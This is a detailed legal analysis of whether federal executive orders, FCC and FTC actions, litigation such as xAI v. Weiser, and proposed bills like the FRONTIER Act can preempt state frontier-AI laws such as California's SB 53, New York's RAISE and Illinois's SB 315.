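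In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. The FCC had repealed the rules by reclassifying broadband, which took it out of the part of the Communications Act that had supported them. It had also forbidden states to adopt similar rules. The court upheld most of the repeal but threw out the ban on state rules, holding that where the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The court left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the repeal, but California's net neutrality law later survived such a challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

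Presidents face a similar limit. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the Supreme Court held that a president's power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". An order authorized by statute can displace state law. In *Letter Carriers v. Austin* (1974), for example, an executive order on labor relations in the federal workforce prevailed over Virginia's libel law. But President George W. Bush did not prevail when he told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that Texas did not have to obey because neither Congress nor the treaties involved had given the president that power.

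### Executive Order 14365 and the litigation task force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The opening of the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America" as his authority but names no particular statute. The order imposes no duties on AI developers and does not purport to void any state law. It consists mostly of instructions to federal officials, which the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) sets out. Some concern funding, while others direct the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard and the FTC to explain when its statute preempts state laws that change AI models' outputs.

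The order also tells the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, one ground the order gives is preemption by "existing Federal regulations". That ground provides little basis for challenging the three frontier laws, since no federal regulation governs developers' safety frameworks, incident reports or audits. The task force can file lawsuits, but it needs a law to base them on. If its lawyers argued that SB 53 interferes with the administration's plans for AI, the state could cite *Garcia* in response.

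The administration's best argument probably comes from foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose information about policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. Presidents had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries to settle Holocaust-era claims, and the Court held that the law interfered with that policy. SB 53 is also a disclosure law, and Trump's order describes American dominance in AI as national policy. But *Garamendi* involved actual agreements with foreign governments in an area where presidents had long settled claims, and in *Medellín* the Court described that line of cases as narrow. A general wish to stay ahead of China looks much more like the preferences that failed to displace state law in *Garcia*.

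The order directs White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, which implies that Congress would have to act. State legislators have not treated the order as binding either. AP reported in June 2026 that states were regulating AI more, six months after Trump warned them not to. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

A separate 2026 executive order concerns voluntary federal reviews of AI models. Because developers may decline these reviews, the reviews impose no federal duty that a state law could contradict. A completed review would resemble Gibbons's steamboat licence only if a statute gave reviewed models a right to enter the market. A voluntary federal standard could still affect state duties if California or New York designated it under the state's incident-reporting provisions, because a designated document need not have the force of law.

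### The FCC inquiry

The FCC raised the subject before Trump signed the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, the administration's July 2025 AI action plan directed the agency to evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act. In September the FCC opened an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks and asked, in one paragraph, about state and local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI".

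Companies answered that the FCC already has the power it needs under Section 253 of the Communications Act, the trade publication PYMNTS reported. That section bars state and local rules that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, anyone from providing telecommunications service, and it authorizes the FCC to preempt them. It grants the kind of power that was missing in *Louisiana*, but only for telecommunications.

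Twenty-three State Attorneys General (2025), including those of Republican-led Tennessee and Utah, replied in December that the idea went far beyond the FCC's authority. They cited state AI laws on matters such as rent-setting software and consumer scams, and argued that none of these is "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (quoted in the law firm Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*).

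Their argument is stronger, as the frontier laws show. A duty to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from laying cable or carrying calls. Section 253 might apply to a state law that barred a telephone company from using AI to run its network, if the ban kept the company from offering service. It is hard to see how it could apply to a rule about reporting the theft of model weights.

The executive order asked for a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would start a proceeding on one (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). A binding standard would overlap directly with the state incident-reporting rules. But the FCC would first have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI developers. Without one, under *Mozilla*, it could not displace state rules either.

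The FCC's effort seems to have stalled at an early stage. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed further comments in the network inquiry on January 15, 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have proposed a rule or issued a preemption ruling on AI since then. An inquiry only gathers comments, so states currently have no FCC requirement on AI to follow.

### The FTC's theory that obeying a state law can deceive consumers

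The FTC has a stronger starting point than the FCC because its main statute applies to most businesses, including AI companies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a policy statement on how that prohibition applies to AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the proposal carries out a directive in Trump's order, which singled out Colorado's AI Act as a law that could force models to "produce false results". The original act required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended differences in how AI systems treat groups.

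The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that people who ask an AI system a question reasonably expect it to aim for an accurate answer. A company may therefore deceive them if it steers the system toward some other goal, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC treats "hallucinations" as a limit of the technology and not, by themselves, as a violation. If a state requires steering that Section 5 forbids, the FTC concludes, federal law impliedly displaces the state law to the extent of the conflict.

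The FTC's proposal includes a good argument against its own last step. Deception depends on what a company tells people, and the FTC accepts that a company may be able to avoid it by truthfully describing its model's aims. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's analysis, calls this a pathway for complying with both laws. The company would disclose clearly, prominently and persistently that its system puts, for example, compliance with state law ahead of users' expectations of accuracy. If adding a notice lets a company obey both laws, the state law is not preempted on grounds of impossibility. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs a federal purpose, but Section 5 allows companies to sell all sorts of products as long as they are honest about them.

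Critics also attacked the earlier steps. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) commented that the statement wrongly assumes AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had not shown why complying with a consumer protection law would deceive anyone. The digital rights group EFF (2026) said that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the plan would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC judge which outputs are accurate enough.

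The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, offered the FTC a more modest reading. The agency may mean only that complying with state law is no defense when a company has deceived people. That would be useful guidance about Section 5 and would leave every state law in force. The group thought the established forms of implied preemption fit the FTC Act poorly.

The FTC can reply that Section 5 is a statute and that it preempts state law, while the statement merely explains how. That is correct, but a judge would then have to find the conflict in Section 5 itself, and the FTC's opinion would not settle the matter. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the FDA had announced in the introduction to a regulation that its approval of drug labels preempted state injury suits. The Supreme Court gave that announcement no weight, partly because the FDA had not asked for comments on the point.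 The FTC did ask for comments, which helps its case, but courts may still reject its reading.

A binding rule would threaten the states more seriously than a policy statement. The FTC can make rules that define specific deceptive practices, although the procedure is slow and requires evidence that a practice is widespread. But the agency could not simply declare a state law unlawful. It tried this in the 1980s with state restrictions on optometry businesses. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990) because the FTC Act gives the agency power over persons and companies, not over states acting as governments.

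The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Adoption would put some pressure on companies, since Arnold & Porter expects it to create a risk of enforcement. It would matter less for the frontier laws than for Colorado's law, because SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not tell developers what their models should say. Even a model's refusal to help build weapons would be a measure the developer chose for its own framework.

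### What the lawsuits are actually about

The federal government's first court challenge to a state AI law did not involve preemption. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court in Denver over the original AI Act, known as SB 24-205. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims:

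1. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to change what Grok says, in violation of the First Amendment.
2. The duties to disclose how it tests for and reduces such discrimination compel speech, also in violation of the First Amendment.
3. The act regulates conduct outside Colorado. xAI gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state that uses Grok for a medical decision.
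4. The act's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.
5. Terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" are too vague to satisfy due process.
6. The act violates equal protection, because it exempts efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The complaint quotes Executive Order 14365 only as evidence of the national interest in AI, in its discussion of the burden on commerce. xAI did not argue that the order, or any other federal law, preempts the act.

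On April 24 the United States asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the judge agreed the same day. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to state AI rules. The department argued that Colorado denied equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to promote diversity. It joined under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the government an automatic right to join certain equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. That right would not help it join a preemption case.

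The case is undecided. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that all sides agreed to pause it, and on April 27 a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to begin enforcing the act or any replacement passed in that session. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which is due within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules. On May 14 the state repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, whose duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, so some or all of the claims may now be moot, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes.

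The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules in August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for October 26. As of mid-November, the docket showed no injunction request and no ruling on any of the six claims. Colorado's law changed because the legislature rewrote it while the case was on hold, not because the federal government defeated it in court. State officials had been calling for changes since 2024.

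Neither the federal government nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53, RAISE or SB 315. xAI has challenged two other state laws. One is a California law on disclosing AI training data. A federal judge declined to block it in March 2026, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025), and xAI has appealed. The other is Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. The judge in that case refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A developer hoping to stop RAISE before it takes effect on January 1 could meet the same objection, since Governor Hochul signed the final version in March.

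The First Amendment claims are a more immediate risk to the frontier laws than preemption, because they need no action by Congress. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 all depend on compelled disclosure, and under xAI's second claim against Colorado, most compelled disclosure would be presumptively unconstitutional. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in the California appeal that courts should apply a more relaxed standard to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. A ruling for xAI would rest on the Bill of Rights and bind Congress too.

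The third and fourth claims against Colorado rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, so a court would test the act against the Constitution rather than a federal statute. Congress can pass a law allowing what the doctrine would otherwise forbid. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight pens, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. A majority also held, for differing reasons, that the producers had failed to state a claim under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which courts use to strike down laws whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds their local benefits. Most of the justices preserved the test.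 The strongest claims now involve discrimination against out-of-state business, but the frontier laws do not discriminate on their face. xAI relies instead on a footnote in *Ross* about laws that directly regulate transactions by people with no connection to the state. That argument would fit poorly against California's law, because many of the leading developers have their headquarters there, and against RAISE, which covers only models with a link to New York.

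### Why withholding money is different

Executive Order 14365 also directs the Commerce Department to make states with certain AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, and other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Losing a grant would not invalidate a state's law, so California could refuse the money and keep enforcing SB 53, and a developer could not use the lost grant as a defense.

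Congress may attach conditions to federal funding to encourage states to change their laws, as it did when it withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Supreme Court upheld that condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), but said conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the funds. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it added that Congress may not threaten to take away so much funding that states have no real choice.

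A more basic problem with the order is that the power to attach conditions to federal funding belongs to Congress. When Trump tried in 2017 to cut off grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, the Ninth Circuit held that he could not do so without Congress's authorization. Lawyers for the states would add that Congress considered a similar AI condition in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the AI moratorium after its sponsors had tied it to broadband funding. The vote did not change the law, but it makes it hard to argue that Congress implicitly approved such a condition.

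The threat can still work without a court ruling on whether the condition is valid, because a legislature that depends on broadband money may drop a bill to protect its grant.

### Whether Congress could simply forbid state AI laws

Congress has the power that the agencies lack, because AI development is plainly interstate commerce. But it must use that power to regulate private parties. Under the anticommandeering rule, Congress may not order states to pass laws or to refrain from passing them.

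*Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) tested the second half of that rule. A 1992 federal statute barred most states from authorizing sports betting. In 2014, New Jersey repealed some of its old prohibitions to allow betting at casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues sued, arguing that the repeal amounted to authorization. The Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to tell New Jersey's legislature what it could not enact. Congress also cannot require states to legislate, and Justice Alito called the distinction between requiring and forbidding legislation empty, though some lawyers had accepted it before *Murphy*.

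The leagues had also defended the statute as ordinary preemption. Alito replied that a valid preemption provision must meet two requirements. It must rest on one of Congress's listed powers, which do not include the Supremacy Clause, and it must be best read as regulating private actors. The betting provision failed the second requirement because it applied only to states, neither giving private businesses a right to take bets nor restricting them.

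Many preemption clauses are worded like orders to state legislatures, but Alito said that the phrasing is not what counts. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, provided that no state could "enact or enforce" a law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. In substance, the clause gave airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct", subject only to federal constraints, so states cannot regulate the fares airlines set.

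The 2025 moratorium falls somewhere between the two statutes. The version that passed the House of Representatives would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Supporters could argue that this gave developers a right to build and sell AI free of state regulation, much as the 1978 act freed airlines. Opponents could answer that the text contained no such right and set no federal rules for AI developers to follow.

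A federal law can probably displace state law without imposing federal duties of its own. The 1978 act was meant to leave fares and routes to the market. Federal control of fares ended within a few years, but the ban on state control stayed. Since 1998, Congress has also barred states from taxing internet access, and it has not imposed a federal tax instead. The Supreme Court has not considered that ban under *Murphy*, so the ban shows only that Congress has long legislated this way.

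A challenger's best evidence is Alito's phrase about federal constraints. After 1978, airlines still had many federal duties, including safety regulation and a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. AI developers would have been subject only to federal laws that apply to businesses generally, such as Section 5 of the FTC Act. A judge who thought that a federal right needs a federal framework could treat the moratorium as a bare command to the states. But nothing in *Murphy* requires a framework, and under that opinion judges must look at what a provision does for private parties. For private developers, a moratorium would more likely than not survive.

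The moratorium would be harder to defend as applied to a state's rules for its own agencies. The House text covered laws on automated decision systems, and some of those laws govern how state officials use AI. Forbidding a state to enforce them would not obviously free any private company from regulation, so that part of the moratorium would look much more like the order to New Jersey.

Congress can avoid most of this litigation by wording the statute carefully. It can give developers an express right to train and release models without complying with specified kinds of state law, or it can regulate developers itself and displace state duties as part of the same scheme. The Obernolte–Trahan draft takes the second approach, pairing its bar on state laws with a federal duty on large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal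 AI Regulatory Standard*. A *Murphy* challenge to that bar would be unlikely to succeed, because the same bill regulates the private companies that the bar protects.

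## Step two: read what Congress says about state law

Lawyers dispute express preemption clauses word by word, even though express preemption looks like the easiest kind to apply. The most detailed of several draft clauses on frontier AI is section 9 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026.

### How judges read an express clause

Judges begin with the ordinary meaning of the words. The Clean Air Act bars states and localities from adopting or trying to enforce any "standard" for emissions from new motor vehicles. The air district for the Los Angeles area required operators of buses, garbage trucks and other fleets to buy cleaner vehicles, but required nothing of carmakers. Lower courts upheld the rules because they thought a "standard" had to bind manufacturers. In *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management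 District* (2004), the Supreme Court consulted a dictionary, found no such limit and held that a rule about purchases could also be a standard.

The next issue is which state duties the clause covers. Federal law bars state laws related to the prices, routes or services of trucking companies "with respect to the transportation of property". A New Hampshire company towed Robert Pelkey's car from his apartment complex and later disposed of it without paying him. When Pelkey sued, the company argued that towing is a trucking service. In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Court unanimously let the suit go ahead because his claims concerned what the company did after the transportation had ended.

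Judges then turn to the exceptions, which can save a law that the main clause would otherwise bar. Congress forbids states to punish employers for hiring unauthorized immigrants "other than through licensing and similar laws". Arizona passed a law to suspend or revoke the business licences of employers who knowingly hired such immigrants. The Court upheld it in *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), although losing a licence can hurt a business more than a fine.

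### Whether doubtful clauses favor the states

When a clause still has two plausible meanings after this process, the presumption against preemption would settle the matter in the state's favor. The classic statement of the presumption is in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), where the Court assumed that Congress does not displace the states' historic police powers (their general authority over health, safety and welfare) "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress".

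*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) applied the presumption to an express clause. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, and she sued its maker, Medtronic, under Florida law. Medtronic relied on a 1976 federal statute that bars state requirements for a medical device "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Although Congress had clearly meant to displace some state law, Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, held that the presumption still helps a judge decide how much. The Court let Lohr's suit proceed. It also held that the statute did not stop Florida from enforcing duties that matched the federal ones.

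Twenty years later the Court took the opposite approach in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Puerto Rico had passed a law that let its public utilities restructure their debts, and bondholders sued. The federal Bankruptcy Code bars a state from forcing such a restructuring on creditors who do not consent. Puerto Rico argued that it was not a "State" under that clause, since Congress had excluded its municipalities from the federal bankruptcy process. The Court rejected this argument 5–2. Justice Thomas wrote that when a statute contains an express preemption clause, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption", and that judges should look to the clause's plain wording as the best evidence of what Congress wanted.

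*Franklin* did not overrule *Lohr*, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how broadly *Franklin* applies. The Fifth Circuit has read it as ending the presumption against preemption in cases involving an express preemption clause. The Third Circuit, in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), kept the presumption for a suit over a hip implant, reasoning that *Franklin* did not involve a subject that states have historically regulated.

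Critics of the presumption argue that Congress has already said it wants to displace state law, so a judge who reads the clause narrowly is substituting a different policy. Its defenders answer that the clause shows only that Congress meant to displace some state law. They would add that a state shouldn't lose its laws to a phrase whose effect nobody in Congress noticed. The justices split five to four on this in *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), a case about "light" cigarettes. The majority said that when a clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily "accept the reading that disfavors pre-emption". All five justices in that majority have since left the Court.

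California, New York and Illinois should therefore not count on the presumption if Congress enacts an express clause. They could fairly argue that it applies to them, because safety rules and business disclosures are traditional state subjects. A developer would reply that frontier AI is a matter of national security and cite *United States v. Locke* (2000). In that case, the Court refused to apply the presumption to Washington State's rules for oil tankers because the federal government had long regulated shipping. The federal government has no comparable history of regulating AI developers.

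### The three subjects in section 9

The main ban in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to states and their subdivisions, such as cities and counties. They may not adopt or enforce any law, regulation, order or other requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers with respect to any Covered Subject Area". The bill lists three such areas:

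- Risk transparency covers a developer's disclosures, to a state or anyone else, about how it manages catastrophic risks and how it tests for them. It also covers disclosures about a model's characteristics, capabilities or training if they relate to those risks.
- Outside auditing covers any assessment, audit or certification of the developer's handling of catastrophic risk "by a person other than its developer". The bill includes rules that make a developer obtain some approval in connection with releasing a model, or give an evaluator access to its weights, training data or source code.
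- Incident reporting covers a developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving a model, and about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

These subjects all concern information about risk, not the level of risk itself. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, which is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. As worded, section 9 would stop a state from making a company publish its safety plan but not from requiring a shutdown switch. The sponsors can hardly have wanted to favor the more intrusive kind of law. But because section 9 gives a developer little help against a shutdown rule, the developer would argue that the rule conflicts with the rest of the Act.

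SB 53 has the same gap, because it requires developers to follow their safety frameworks, which is conduct, as well as publish them, which is disclosure. Whistleblower protection also seems to fall outside the list, because the covered disclosures are those made "by a developer" and an employee who warns the authorities isn't speaking for the developer.

In other respects the ban is wider than the federal duties that would replace state law. The bill would require a published framework only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI development spending over three years would be above the states' $500 million threshold but would not have to publish a framework under the federal bill. Section 9 protects AI developers of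 every size, so it could remove the state duty without imposing a federal one.

The transparency and auditing subjects probably reach only laws about frontier models, because the bill defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of those models. The incident-reporting subject lacks that limit. It refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which could include a security breach at a small company with a modest model, depending on what counts as an AI model. But its heading refers to "frontier AI", and a court may use a heading to resolve an ambiguity.

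The phrase "a person other than its developer" may not cover state governments, because courts usually presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include a government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the US Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). A state that set up its own laboratory and required developers to submit models for testing could argue that the laboratory is not a "person." But the same subject mentions registration and other approvals, which usually come from governments, so the argument might well fail.

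### What counts as a "new" obligation

The hardest word in section 9 is "new", because the bill does not define it or say what a state obligation must be newer than. It could mean at least three things:

- An obligation could be new if a state imposes it after Congress passes the Act. Section 9 would then freeze state law in place. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 would survive, but other states could not copy them.
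- An obligation could be new if it did not exist before the state law that created it. SB 53 created new obligations in this sense in 2025, so California would have to stop enforcing them as far as they fall within the covered subjects.
- An obligation could be new if it adds to what the federal Act requires. State duties that match the federal ones would survive, and those that go further would not.

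The timing reading is the most natural one. When a legislature bans "new" construction in a flood zone, residents do not expect to lose their existing houses. This reading also keeps the word from being redundant. Nearly every law that imposes an obligation creates one that did not exist before, so if SB 53's duties were "new" because California invented them, Congress could have left the word out. Nor is the word needed to separate AI-specific duties from older general ones, because the bill already protects general laws in an exception.

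Congress has a well-known phrase for comparing state requirements with federal duties, "different from, or in addition to", which the Court interpreted in *Lohr*. Drafters who wanted to bar only additional requirements could have used it.

The best textual argument against the timing reading, which relies on the words "adopt or enforce", is weaker than it looks. If section 9 concerns only future laws, a ban on adopting them might seem enough, so "enforce" suggests that the section also displaces some existing laws. But Congress often pairs the two verbs, as in the airline statute discussed in *Murphy*, and a ban on enforcement is useful even for future laws because a developer can invoke it if a state passes a forbidden law anyway.

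Congress could easily have settled the point, as other statutes show. The 1976 medical device law bars states from keeping requirements "in effect" as well as establishing them. When Congress rewrote the federal law on toxic chemicals in 2016, it barred states from continuing to enforce certain restrictions but expressly preserved those imposed before April 22 of that year. The Fair Credit Reporting Act preserves particular Massachusetts and California provisions by citation. The FRONTIER Act has no phrase that clearly ends or clearly saves existing state laws, so each side can argue from the comparison.

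The word may be a result of fast drafting. The bill's definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions section, but that section has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). A court can correct an obvious mistake in a cross-reference, but is much less willing to delete a word that makes sense as written.

Even on the timing reading, RAISE and SB 315 raise the question of whether an obligation is new if it was enacted before section 9 but takes effect afterward. If Congress passed section 9 in 2027, before Illinois's audit duty begins, a developer could argue that the duty is new because it had never bound anyone. Illinois would answer that its law imposed the duty in 2026 and only postponed the start. Later amendments would also be at risk. If California expanded SB 53's definitions to cover more developers, it would impose new obligations on them.

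### How much the sponsors' summary would count

The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan weighs against the timing reading, because it names as targets the same three state laws that reading would leave alone. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, another supporter, Rep. Scott Peters, praised the bill for offering "clear, uniform" standards in place of a patchwork across fifty states.

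A textualist judge, who looks for the meaning an ordinary reader would have given the enacted words, would give the summary little weight. Members of Congress vote on the bill and the president signs it, but neither approves the summary, and many members might never read it. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court ranked floor statements by individual legislators "among the least illuminating forms of legislative history". A document on one member's website deserves even less weight.

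The summary is at most weak evidence of usage. It suggests that people familiar with the subject thought "new" could describe SB 53, but in the same paragraph the sponsors repeat the phrase "new substantive obligations" without explaining it.

A developer would have a stronger argument from the rest of the bill, which lets state attorneys general opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties. This makes good sense if states are giving up their own reporting systems and gaining a role in the federal one. It would also work if states kept their own systems too, so it doesn't settle the matter.

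Judges who use legislative history more freely might accept the sponsors' explanation, particularly if a committee report repeated it before a vote. On the July text alone, the three states have the better argument before a textualist court, though not by a wide margin. If the court also applied the presumption against preemption, they would probably win. A sponsor who wants to displace the existing laws should change the wording rather than rely on the summary.

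### "Substantive obligations" and "with respect to"

In section 9, "substantive" more likely separates duties from the means of enforcing them. It cannot exempt rules about paperwork, because the covered subjects consist largely of paperwork and the ban would then prohibit almost nothing. A state that made it a state-law offence to miss the federal reporting deadline could argue that it had added a penalty but no duty, much as Florida was free in *Lohr* to enforce duties that matched federal ones. Section 9 also would not affect a state law that imposes no obligation on developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes one in Virginia, which requires officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations is feasible.

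The phrase "with respect to" affects how far the ban extends beyond a bare duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report. California's prohibition on materially false statements about catastrophic risk is easy to describe as an obligation with respect to disclosure, even though it requires no one to disclose anything. The duty to follow a published framework is harder to classify. A developer could argue that the duty exists only because the framework was published, while California could argue that the duty governs what the company does in its laboratories.

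States might cite *Dan's City* for a narrow reading, because the Court relied on the same three words in that case. But in the trucking statute, the phrase narrowed a very broad ban. In section 9, it is the only link between the forbidden obligation and the covered subject, and the Court has often read such connecting phrases broadly. A court would probably find that section 9 covers the ban on false statements, and could rule either way on the duty to follow a framework.

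### The four exceptions

Section 9 lists four kinds of state law that it does not affect.

The exception for generally applicable laws covers laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", such as an ordinary fraud statute. It does not cover SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, which expressly apply to AI developers.

The bill also lets states regulate how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI systems, including through civil rights and privacy laws. In doing so, states must not impose substantive obligations on developers regarding the development, training, evaluation or release of models. A state could therefore require a hospital to check an AI diagnosis, but it could not use this exception to require the developer to test the model first.

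That condition only limits what the exception saves, and a state law needs the exception only if the main ban covers it. The wording therefore does not support reading the condition as a separate ban, which a developer might try in order to reach the shutdown rule that the three subjects leave out. Still, the condition suggests that the drafters expected states to stay out of model development altogether, and a judge looking for Congress's purpose might give it some weight.

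The exception for laws protecting minors has no such condition. A state could apparently require developers to report incidents in which a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, even though incident reporting is a covered subject.

The last exception lets states regulate their own purchase and use of AI systems, which could give them considerable leverage. California could refuse to buy AI services from any company that had not published a safety framework or passed an outside audit. Without the exception, a developer could challenge that policy by citing *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), in which the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. The Court saw Wisconsin's policy as regulation through purchasing power. An express exception for rules "governing the procurement" of AI would make that objection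 hard to sustain, although companies that sell nothing to the state could ignore its purchasing conditions.

All four exceptions begin with the words "Nothing in this section", so they limit only section 9. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a savings clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. A state law within one of the exceptions could still fail if it conflicted with the federal duties elsewhere in the bill.

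Section 9 also has no delayed start and no end date. Acts of Congress take effect on enactment unless they provide otherwise, so the ban would apply at once, but developers would have at least a year before they had to publish a federal framework or undergo a federal audit. If the ban reached SB 53, California's framework duty would lapse before the federal one began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized the sponsors' June draft on similar grounds, warning of a gap if Congress displaced state laws before the federal standards and the assessors to apply them existed.

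### How the other federal proposals compare

Most of the alternatives are less finished than the FRONTIER Act, and some have no statutory text.

| Proposal | State laws it would bar | State laws it would leave | Likely effect on the three frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March 2026 | Those that impose "undue burdens" | Those whose burdens are not undue | Depends on how Congress turns the phrase into a test |
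| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Laws on use and deployment | Displaced at least in large part |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New substantive obligations in three subjects, with no end date | The four exceptions and anything outside the three subjects | Sponsors intended to displace them; the word "new" may save them |
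| Senate talks led by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September 2026 | State AI laws, according to press reports of a draft | Not settled | Probably displaced if that draft became law |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Those weaker than the federal rules | Stronger state laws | Stronger duties survive |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Those weaker than the federal rules | Stronger state laws | Stronger duties survive |

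"Undue burdens" works as a political goal but would be a poor preemption clause. Any compliance cost is a burden, and whether it is undue depends on how much a judge values the safety benefit. Courts already make a similar comparison under the *Pike* test for state laws that burden interstate commerce, and the results are hard to predict. If Congress copied the phrase without defining it, companies could not know which state laws they still had to follow until courts ruled on each one.

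### Whether the June draft was sweeping or narrow

The June draft produced the sharpest disagreement over wording. Its supporters could point to three limits reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026): the clause covered only laws "specifically" regulating development, left use and deployment to the states, and lasted three years. The 2025 moratorium had been longer and much broader.

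Critics focused on how broadly the draft defined development. DLA Piper quotes the definition as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". That covers nearly everything a developer does to a model before release, from choosing the training data to testing for bias. The clause also applied to any AI model, while the draft's federal safety duties applied only to frontier developers. For example, a developer could argue that California's law on disclosing AI training data, which xAI is challenging, specifically regulates the way companies build models, even though the law has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

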